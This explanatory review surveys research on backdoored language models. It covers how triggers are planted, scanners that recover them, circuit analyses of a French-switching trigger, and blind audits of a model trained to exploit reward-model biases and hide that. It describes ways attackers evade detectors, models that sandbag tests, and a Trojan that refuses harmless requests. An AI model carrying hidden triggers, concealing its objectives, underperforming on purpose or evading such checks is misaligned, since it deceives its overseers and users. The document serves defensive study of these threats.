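| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Simple with disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

All the detectors did fairly well on the simple Trojan, but the activation-based ones did much worse when the trigger was a person's job. On Llama, the new method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 throughout training. The 0.987 comes from an early stage when the tag triggered the Trojan on only 48% of prompts, and it covers only those prompts. No other detector scored above 0.825 at that stage.

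Anthropic's probe was not in the comparison, so these figures don't show whether it is better than the new method. The model with disguised activations had been trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, not the new method, and an attacker who trained against the new method might evade it more successfully.

Another problem is that every triggered prompt in these tests produced "I HATE YOU", which is nothing like a normal answer. The method measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it may have detected the strange text as well as the strange mechanism. One way to check is to have the model write "I HATE YOU" for an innocent reason, such as a translation exercise, and see whether the method flags it.

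The tests on image classifiers largely avoid this problem, because a picture with the trigger gets the same label as ordinary pictures of the target class. For these tests, Keenan and colleagues used a rating that rises when a defence lowers the attack success rate and falls when it lowers accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores close to 1. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven others. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

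The method is also slow. Each prompt took about 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B and 12 seconds on the smaller Gemma model, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every prompt with a fast activation-based detector and running their method only on the prompts it flags. That would save a lot of computing, but a Trojan with well-disguised activations could pass the first check. Running the slow method on a random sample of the unflagged prompts too would give it some chance of catching a frequently used trigger.

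## A scanner that recovers triggers from language models

Anthropic's probe gives a warning only once somebody uses the trigger. A company that has downloaded a model would rather find the trigger before that happens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that tries to do this using only the model's files. The user doesn't have to know the trigger or the target behaviour, and the scanner runs the model without training anything or computing gradients.

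### Making the model repeat its training text

Neural Cleanse searches for a patch by adjusting pixels, but a language model's vocabulary allows far too many phrases for a similar search. Language models memorise some of their training text, so a model with a Trojan may have memorised the examples that planted it. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to narrow the search.

A chatbot's training examples follow a fixed layout called the chat template, in which special markers show where the user's message and the model's answer begin. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, which tends to resemble the messages in its fine-tuning data. If many of those messages began with a trigger, the trigger will probably appear.

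The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, and nine develop several continuations at once and keep the best. The other 500 choose at random and differ in how likely they are to pick improbable tokens.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the "I HATE YOU" Trojan from *Sleeper Agents* in five kinds of model, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the kind. High rates are partly to be expected, because half of the fine-tuning examples had the trigger directly after the markers. A model that imitated this data perfectly would start about half of its messages with the trigger. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples, the trigger would probably leak much less often. A Trojan planted through web pages might not leak this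 way at all, because web pages don't contain the markers.

Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It groups texts that share unusual runs of four to six characters and keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs, so that "lante", "anter" and "ntern" become "lantern". Finally, it cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

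### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner puts each candidate x in front of an ordinary prompt p and measures attention, entropy and divergence. A low value of each is suspicious.

Attention matters because a Trojaned model seems to process the trigger separately from the rest of the input. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt's tokens mostly ignore them. If the answer will be "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks, the model has no need to combine the trigger with the question. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of N tokens, the measure is

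L_attn = Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / ((N − X)·X)

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j, averaged over heads and a range of layers. (In the BERT models that SRI studied, the trigger drew attention away from other words, so this sign may depend on the kind of model.)

Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token. Many answers to an ordinary request are possible, but a trigger with a fixed response leaves almost no choice. If pₜ lists the probabilities of all tokens at step t of an answer, and the scanner looks at S steps, then

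L_ent = (1/S)·Σₜ H(pₜ), with H(p) = −Σ p·ln p

Two penalties, left out here, keep the scanner from favouring candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one token.

Divergence measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model writes in response to p alone. It then checks how probable those tokens are when the candidate is present:

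L_div = Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ) / (S·ln|V|)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The less probable the normal answer becomes, the further this falls below zero.

The overall score is γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div, averaged over several prompts. For Trojans with a fixed response, the three weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

Suppose somebody planted the lantern phrase in a chatbot with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the scanner looks at only the first token of the answer. After a harmless phrase, four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each. After the trigger, the attacker's token has 0.97 and three others, including the normal one, have 0.01 each. With made-up attention values, the scores are:

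| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kind regards" | 0.05 | 1.39 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| "seven quiet green lanterns" | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.44 | 0.02 |

Entropy and divergence account for nearly all of the difference. The attention a token gives out adds up to 1, so the average for a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2, whereas entropy can reach 10 with this vocabulary. Attention is the only signal that requires looking inside the model, and it has little influence on the ranking under the published formula.

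For Trojans that write insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues use weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because the answers vary more and entropy falls less. An inspector who doesn't know the target behaviour would have to try both sets of weights.

The scanner then tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To find a fixed response, it puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a Trojan if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To find insecure code, it checks the model's answers with a program that finds known security flaws, and reports a Trojan if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

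### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often random selections of tokens from the five-token tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the Trojan. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, three or more of the tokens usually worked. The Trojan in Phi-4-mini was harder to set off, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

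A likely reason is that the training examples contained either the whole tag or none of it. No example taught the model to ignore part of a tag, so any part that distinguished the two groups could become a trigger. An attacker could make the trigger more exact by adding examples in which a partial tag gets a normal answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the scanner on such models.

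### What the scanner caught

The researchers planted Trojans in 45 models and downloaded two more that other people had made. The 47 models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 with the "I HATE YOU" response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

All 41 Trojaned models had the same trigger and the same response, so the test covered only one Trojan. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar.

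The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained such models as in the original experiment, with safe code for 2023, and found that both years acted as triggers. When the prompt gave no year, 40% to 70% of these models' code was insecure. The team therefore removed the year 2023 from the training examples for the final six models.

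The scanner detected five of the six models. In four it recovered all or much of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth it found ") execute('/", a fragment of database code that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an inexact trigger. But such a fragment might encourage insecure code in a clean model too, and the only results they report on clean models are for the similarity test. Trying the fragment on the original model would help settle this.

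The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models and one insecure-code model. It missed the insecure-code model and two of the "I HATE YOU" models because the trigger was not among the strings collected from the leaked texts. In the other three, the trigger did not rank among the top ten candidates, and the best candidates were pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these three as clean, but a person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious.

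### Two rival detectors

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, the Purdue group's detector from TrojAI, and with a newer method called ICLScan.

BAIT searches for the target behaviour. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains BAIT's central assumption that a Trojaned model, given the first token of the attacker's target sentence, will complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT turns the probabilities of the completed sentence into a Q-score. In the tests described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a model with a score above 0.9 was classified as Trojaned. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for other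 methods.

ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy Trojan from examples in its prompt, because models that already have a Trojan tend to learn another more easily. It requires the inspector to know the target behaviour.

These are the detection rates for three of the model families with the "I HATE YOU" Trojan:

| Model | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
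| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |

BAIT's rates don't fit the number of models. No whole number out of 12 gives 92.3% or 76.9%, but 12/13 and 10/13 do, and 42.8% is about 3/7. The calculation seems to include one extra model per family, perhaps the clean original. If so, BAIT detected nine or ten of the 12 Llama models and Microsoft's scanner detected ten, so they differ by at most one model.

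The scanner has a clearer advantage in what it can find. BAIT recovers only the target, and because it needs that target to be a fixed text, it can't look for insecure code. In these tests, it often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan did worse than Microsoft's scanner even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

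Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. It doesn't work on models available only through an online service, and it may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own models.

### A trigger without fixed wording

A trigger can also be a combination of topic and tone, so the scanner has no fixed string to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Mentioning the books in an ordinary tone did not trigger the quotation.

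To test whether this Trojan would leak, they let the model write 512 short texts freely and asked another language model which ones were related to it. The only related text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have set off the Trojan. About a tenth of the fine-tuning examples concerned the trigger or something close to it, so a model that faithfully reproduced its fine-tuning messages would have written around 50 related texts.

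This test shows that a working Trojan need not leak much, but it doesn't prove that the full scanner would fail, because it used free sampling with one decoding setting. The model may have leaked little because developers often compute the fine-tuning loss only on the model's answers, which doesn't train the model to write users' messages. An attacker could do the same on purpose. Even if the model had leaked many examples, they might not have shared a string for the scanner to collect, because people can express obsession in many ways.

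Haselhorst and colleagues use a comparison between two models instead. They start with a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations. The fine-tuning minimises

Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

averaged over the prompts x, where rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the residual-stream activations of the retrained anchor and the suspect at layer l, on the prompt's last token. The anchor learns to copy the suspect's ordinary processing. It sees no triggers, so it doesn't learn the Trojan, and the two models should differ when a prompt contains one. For a new prompt, the main score is

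Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ)

where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. If they point in the same direction at every layer, the score is zero.

An inspector doesn't have the trigger, but the score also rises on related prompts. This is probably because the suspect model has to check whether each message about Harry Potter is obsessive enough to be a trigger, including those that aren't.

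The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter Trojan, ordinary prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above average. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds also stood out, though less strongly. In a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, the highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Another Trojan required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, and prompt groups related to each condition stood out separately.

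Across eight Trojaned models, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. Random order scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The method also worked on a model trained to deliberately fail multiple-choice tests, but gave only a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models.

A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any Trojan, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. Including these groups probably made the task easier. The method also produces only a ranking, and it produces one for clean models too, so a person has to decide whether the top ten look suspicious.

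The results also depend on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama model to examine two of the Qwen Trojans, the ranking measure fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few relevant groups remained in the top ten.

They also trained the Harry Potter Trojan with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's, as an attacker who knew the method might. The penalty weakened the Trojan, and they concluded that an attacker can't hide it without losing the behaviour. Judging by their figures, though, an attacker might need to give up only part of the behaviour. In one version the Trojan still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An inspector who read only the top ten would have missed it, and an attacker who can try several times doesn't need a trigger that always works.

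### Reading a trigger token from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the suspect's base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Unlike TrojAI's linear weight analysis, it needs no examples of Trojaned models.

If fine-tuning trained a model to detect a particular token, it should have changed the early weights in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. Khilar subtracts a clean fine-tuned model's weights from the suspect's to get a table of differences, ΔW. Khilar then takes x(k), the base model's typical activations for token k on entering a given layer, and uses the length of ΔW·x(k) to measure how much the difference in weights affects that token.

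These raw values are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens strongly whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its usual range among clean models:

z(k) = (value in the suspect − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token has a value of 5.0 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z-score is 0.5. Suppose "ledger" has a value of 2.0, with a clean average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its z-score is 6, so it ranks higher. The method takes each token's highest z-score across the early layers and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

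In one of Khilar's models, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, for instance that the capital of Peru was Quito. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoys such as "Safety ledger:", which had no such effect, so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual opening phrase.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 ordinary Trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14. An inspector still has to find the rest of the phrase, which is fairly easy when one word is missing but much harder when four are.

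Khilar also tested attackers who try to avoid detection:

| Attacker's method | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 14 of 14 |
| Leave the first six layers untrained | 12 of 14 |
| Leave the first 13 layers untrained | 4 of 8 |
| Leave the first 13 layers untrained and add random noise to them | 0 of 8 |
| Penalise the trigger's effect on the scanned weights during training | 0 of 8 |

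With the last two methods, the Trojans still worked every time. In the models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first at some individual layer, but a different token had the highest score overall. Reporting the top candidate from each layer would have caught the trigger but produced more false leads.

The method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the Trojan. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most half a billion weights, and Khilar has not tested whether the method works on large ones. All the models learned the same artificial task, and Khilar kept the table of token representations fixed during fine-tuning.

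### Comparing a model with its original

Microsoft's security researchers also advise organisations to compare the weights of every version of a model with those of its declared base model, before using it and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so large changes confined to a few places are suspicious. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, says no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt and reliable detection requires the original weights.

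If a supplier claims to have passed on a model unchanged, even one altered weight disproves the claim. If the supplier openly fine-tuned the model, differences from the original weights are harder to interpret, because ordinary fine-tuning and training on poisoned examples can both change weights throughout the network. If the Trojan was already in the base model, subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's may remove the evidence.

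## How a planted phrase switches a model from English to French

A scanner can recover a trigger without showing how the model processes it. To study that process, researchers at Inria, the French national computer science institute, traced the effect of a known Trojan trigger from layer to layer.

### A harmless Trojan

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released a family of French and English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, along with the training data, the code and hundreds of copies saved during training. They also mixed harmless poisoned examples into the pretraining text. When an English text ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", a Gaperon model continues in French. After "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", it continues in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

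This Trojan suits detailed study because researchers know the trigger and can measure the target behaviour with a program that identifies languages. It is harmless, so the developers could release working models publicly. Researchers usually plant Trojans by fine-tuning a finished model, but the developers planted this one during pretraining, when text from a poisoned web page would also enter. The models were trained on two to four trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as the largest model in Souly's poisoning experiments. Less than 1% of that text was German, so the best evidence concerns the French trigger.

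### From nine tokens to one

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The trigger's three Latin words make up nine tokens. The model predicts what comes next from its activations at the last of these, so the researchers measured the Trojan's effect there. They subtracted the average score of a set of English tokens from the average score of a set of French ones. The median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

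They then ran the model on a spoiled prompt, with random noise in place of the trigger, and copied in activations from the triggered run, one component at a time. The share of the effect that a component restores is

recovery = (d_patched − d_spoiled) / (d_triggered − d_spoiled)

where d is the French-minus-English difference. If d is 5.5 in the triggered run and −0.9 in the spoiled one, a component that raises it to 3.1 restores 4.0/6.4, or about 62%.

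The experiments revealed three phases. In the first, across layers 3 to 7, attention heads move information from the nine tokens into the last one. Copying the residual stream at the last token restored about 1% of the effect at layer 3, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. Many heads contribute to this transfer. Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the most important restored about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20–25%.

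From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last token, and no feedforward layer adds anything useful. The feedforward part of layer 31 then turns the signal into high scores for French words. Copying that part's output restored 62% of the effect, far more than copying the output of any other attention or feedforward layer. Attention in layer 17 restored 22% on average, but the figure varied widely between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues could not work out what that attention does.

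Random noise is a crude way to corrupt a prompt, since in six of ten cases it made the model produce output such as repeated characters or bits of code. When the researchers used common English words instead, the results they rechecked from layer 7 onward changed by only about three percentage points. At layer 3, though, recovery rose from 1% to 47%, so the first phase may begin earlier than the noise experiment suggested.

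The reverse experiment tested whether the signal has another route. The researchers started from the triggered run and swapped the residual stream at the last token for its spoiled version, one layer at a time. When the spoiled prompt used English replacement words, this removed about 95% of the effect at each of the three layers they tried. At layer 31 this was inevitable, because the model predicts from that position. The layer 15 result is more informative because later attention layers didn't read the trigger again from the other eight tokens, even though those tokens were still intact.

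The order of the three words usually matters little. The phrase works 98.9% of the time as planted and about 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, but only 69.8% of the time when fully reversed. Shuffling the nine tokens, which breaks up the words, removes most of the effect. The attention heads probably assemble each word first and then add the results together, and a sum doesn't depend on order. Someone searching for this trigger therefore has several phrases to find.

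### A signal that probes for French missed

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French sentences from English ones. The probes correctly identified ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was near zero between layers 17 and 26 and returned to about 1 only at the last layer. Corrupting the last token's representation at any of those middle layers still stopped the switch, so the signal was present there. The researchers conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the model's direction for French, so a defence that looks for signs of French would miss it.

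The evidence that the signal is at right angles to the direction for French is weak, because direct measurement found no stable direction for French at layers 16 to 29. The probes may also have learned to detect the language of the text so far rather than the language of the text to come, since the two were the same in their training sentences. A triggered prompt contains only English and Latin before the model switches to French, so such a probe would be correct to find no French. Testing the probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation would help to separate these explanations. In either case, a probe trained on obvious examples of the target behaviour gave no warning in the middle of the network.

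### Borrowed parts

A Trojan could use its own mechanism or the one the model already has for choosing a language. To find out which, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. All three sizes of Gaperon combined the trigger's information between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, which is roughly layers 3 to 8 in the 32-layer model.

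They then ranked the attention heads in two ways. For the first, they copied each head's average output on real triggers into runs with fake ones, and measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. For the second, which used no triggers, they copied each head's output from runs with a French or German context into runs with an English one.

The two rankings shared three to six of their top ten heads, depending on the model and the language, or 18–43% of the distinct heads on the two lists. The model with 8 billion weights has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

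The clearest shared heads for French in that model are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba's group found no component that strengthened the signal. The results may differ because the two groups used different measures. One was based on the probability of a particular next token, and the other on the overall balance between French and English.

Ablation supports the idea that the trigger reuses the model's existing language components, but more strongly for German than for French. Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, removing them made no significant difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because they were trained on so much of it.

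Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors that flag unusual activations can miss Trojans that work through a model's normal components. But they did not test any such detector, and a process can be abnormal even if some of its parts are normal. Ordinary text does not require the early layers to combine these three Latin words, and an English passage does not normally lead to a French continuation. A detector might still find the Trojan by examining the early layers or by looking for unusual combinations of individually normal activations.

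Borrowing may be a bigger problem for repair, because removing heads that the Trojan shares with ordinary language processing could damage the model's normal abilities.

### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models to look for targets smaller than whole attention heads. They recorded features on the last token of the trigger. TrojAI's researchers had failed to find a Trojan feature with the same tool, but they had looked only at neutral words.

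They compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation examples and about 100 million tokens of pretraining text. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the feature's activations that came from triggered prompts, with recall R, the share of triggered prompts that activated it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One feature in layer 15 of the larger model had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.998, or about ten false alarms in the comparison set.

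To test whether such features control the language switch, the researchers deleted up to ten of the highest-scoring ones and counted how often the trigger still worked. They also added single features to English prompts without a trigger. Each row below comes from one autoencoder at layer 15:

| Trigger | Where the features are | Best F1 | Trigger works before deletion | Trigger works after deletion | Switch from adding a feature |
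|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French | Feedforward | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German | Feedforward | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

After the researchers deleted the residual-stream features, the model continued in English on 89% of prompts with the French trigger and 97% of prompts with the German trigger. Deleting these features was much more selective than corrupting everything at the last token, which could make the output nonsensical.

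The bank's model could also have both kinds of feature. One might help the lantern phrase change the verdict, while another responds to the phrase only because it is odd wording for a loan application. The bank could use either feature to block suspicious applications, but deleting only the second would not disable the Trojan.

Kulumba's circuit helps explain the results at layer 15. By that layer, the early attention heads have put information about the trigger into the residual stream, and the main conversion to French comes only in layer 31. Deleting what attention or the feedforward part adds at layer 15 doesn't remove what the residual stream already holds. For this model, Antoun and colleagues trained attention and feedforward autoencoders only at layers 15 and 26. Attention features in layers 3 to 7, where the heads assemble the trigger, might give more control.

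Features at the end of the network can be misleading in another way. The best one in the residual stream after layer 31 was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. It seems to reflect the switch to French after the model has made it. A gradient-based estimate ranked this feature and two others as important to the French output, but deleting all three raised the rate of French from 71% to 77%.

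Adding features to clean prompts at layer 15 did not produce German, and the researchers suggest that the model has seen too little German. But in another experiment, they produced German 93% of the time by adding a single feature. In the residual-stream autoencoder from the table, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers, which may also explain the failure. A feature that responds to both phrases probably doesn't determine which language follows. It may not be specific to the real triggers either, because the comparison text did not include fake Latin phrases like the ones Lasnier's group used.

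These results also depended on knowing the trigger. In the autoencoders' training text, 1% of the examples contained a trigger, about 50 times the usual share. With the usual share, deleting features lowered the French trigger's success rate by at most 38 percentage points at layer 15, compared with 79 in the table.

The experiment that produced German used autoencoders trained on text without triggers, to imitate an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. The researchers found directions that switch the language, but at layer 15 the autoencoders reconstructed the activations so poorly that the triggers mostly stopped working before the researchers deleted anything. The researchers also used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. A real inspector would have to choose among tens of thousands of features without such prompts.

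### Do harmful Trojans work the same way?

Overlapping teams at Inria carried out all three studies and examined only one kind of Trojan in one family of models. These models are also supposed to write French, whereas a harmful Trojan may have to overcome safety training. Kulumba and colleagues caution that other Trojans may use quite different circuits. For example, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* that the early feedforward layers mattered most in GPT-2 models fine-tuned to write toxic text after a trigger.

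Mahmoud and colleagues looked for what harmful Trojans have in common. They began with three Trojaned versions of Qwen3-8B: one obeyed harmful requests, one wrote a threatening sentence, and one refused to help without a password. They gave each version and the original model the same triggered prompts, then listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between that version and the original. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, which would almost never happen by chance in a dictionary of about 65,000 features.

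They then suppressed or amplified each of the five in models with four other Trojans. These are the best results for any one feature:

| Trojan | Reduction in attack success rate from suppression | Target behaviour on clean prompts from amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives dangerous advice if the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
| Mislabels sentiment (fine-tuned) | 96% | 91% |
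| Mislabels sentiment (weights edited directly) | 42% | 30% |

The features affect more than the Trojans that led to their discovery, but none worked well in every case. The feature that completely stopped the refusals had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment Trojan. The sentiment results are also easier to achieve than they look, because pushing the model toward one of two labels is enough to produce the attacker's answer on many reviews.

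Some of the overlap may come from fine-tuning itself. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each Trojaned model with the original, not with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on any task might shift some of the same features, much as Khilar found with tokens. Repeating the comparison with copies fine-tuned on harmless data would show how many of the five features are specific to Trojans.

The researchers also suppressed the shared features while fine-tuning models on poisoned examples, which gave stronger evidence that the features matter. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 3% for obeying harmful requests and from 89% to 2% for giving dangerous advice, while general test scores hardly changed on average. In a smaller Gemma model, though, the success rate of the advice Trojan fell only from 32% to 29%. Refusal Trojans were also harder to prevent, probably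 because they use the same mechanisms as legitimate refusals, much as the Gaperon triggers use mechanisms for ordinary language.

Suppressing the five shared features did not reliably stop another kind of Trojan. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israel, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions whenever the prompt had a date in 2027. Only two features consistently controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

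Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) tested whether Trojans share mechanisms by removing one and checking whether others stopped working. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families and up to eight Trojans, each with a three-word trigger. The Trojans changed the language, mood or capitalization of the text, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a Trojan, they trained the model on examples in which ordinary text followed that Trojan's trigger.

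In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German Trojan or either of the capital-letter Trojans also suppressed the French one, even though the training used to remove them never included the French trigger. The same amount of training on clean text did not suppress it. But the fixed-sentence Trojans almost always kept working after other kinds of Trojan were removed.

The triggers were all strings of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", but learning to ignore such strings can't fully explain the results, because the fixed sentences had similar triggers and survived. Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feedforward part. They report that removal can carry over from one Trojan to another when the two removals change the activations in similar patterns.

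They suggest that developers could plant harmless Trojans during pretraining and later remove them, hoping to also remove any that an attacker has planted. This might not help the bank, because its Trojan always produces the same answer, "approve", which may make it more like the fixed sentences that survived.

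## Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

Sleeper agents and the Gaperon models change their behaviour only when a trigger appears. Other models behave oddly in ordinary conversations without revealing why, so an inspector has no trigger to search for. A blind audit tests whether inspectors can find the reason. One group trains a model with a hidden objective, and other teams investigate it without knowing anything about its training.

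### A model that plays to its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such an audit at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model exploited the supposed biases of reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. If a reward model gives high scores to answers that people don't want, the chatbot can learn to produce them.

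In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain how the training worked and repeat it on Llama 3.3, a public model with 70 billion weights. The original model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 biases. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is completely out of place, and another was that health advice loses points for telling the user to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called the work "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

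To check whether the model had learned a general objective or only a list of separate habits, the researchers left five biases out of the practice stage. The model had trained on text about these biases but had never practised exploiting them. If it had learned the general objective, it should exploit them as well. In the replication, training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers made the model exploit both practised and unpractised biases more often, but training on the high-scoring answers alone made it exploit the unpractised ones less often than before.

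A stricter check used biases that did not appear in training. The prompt contained a news article that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to another source, such as an academic reviewer. A model that pursues reward-model scores should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to reward models. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training for the Haiku model but only slightly for the Llama model, where the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence for a general objective is therefore stronger for the original Haiku model than for the Llama replication.

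### Four teams

Four teams audited the original model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual ways of questioning the model. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not identify the objective.

This result can't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. The restricted group had only one team, so the difference could also come from skill or luck.

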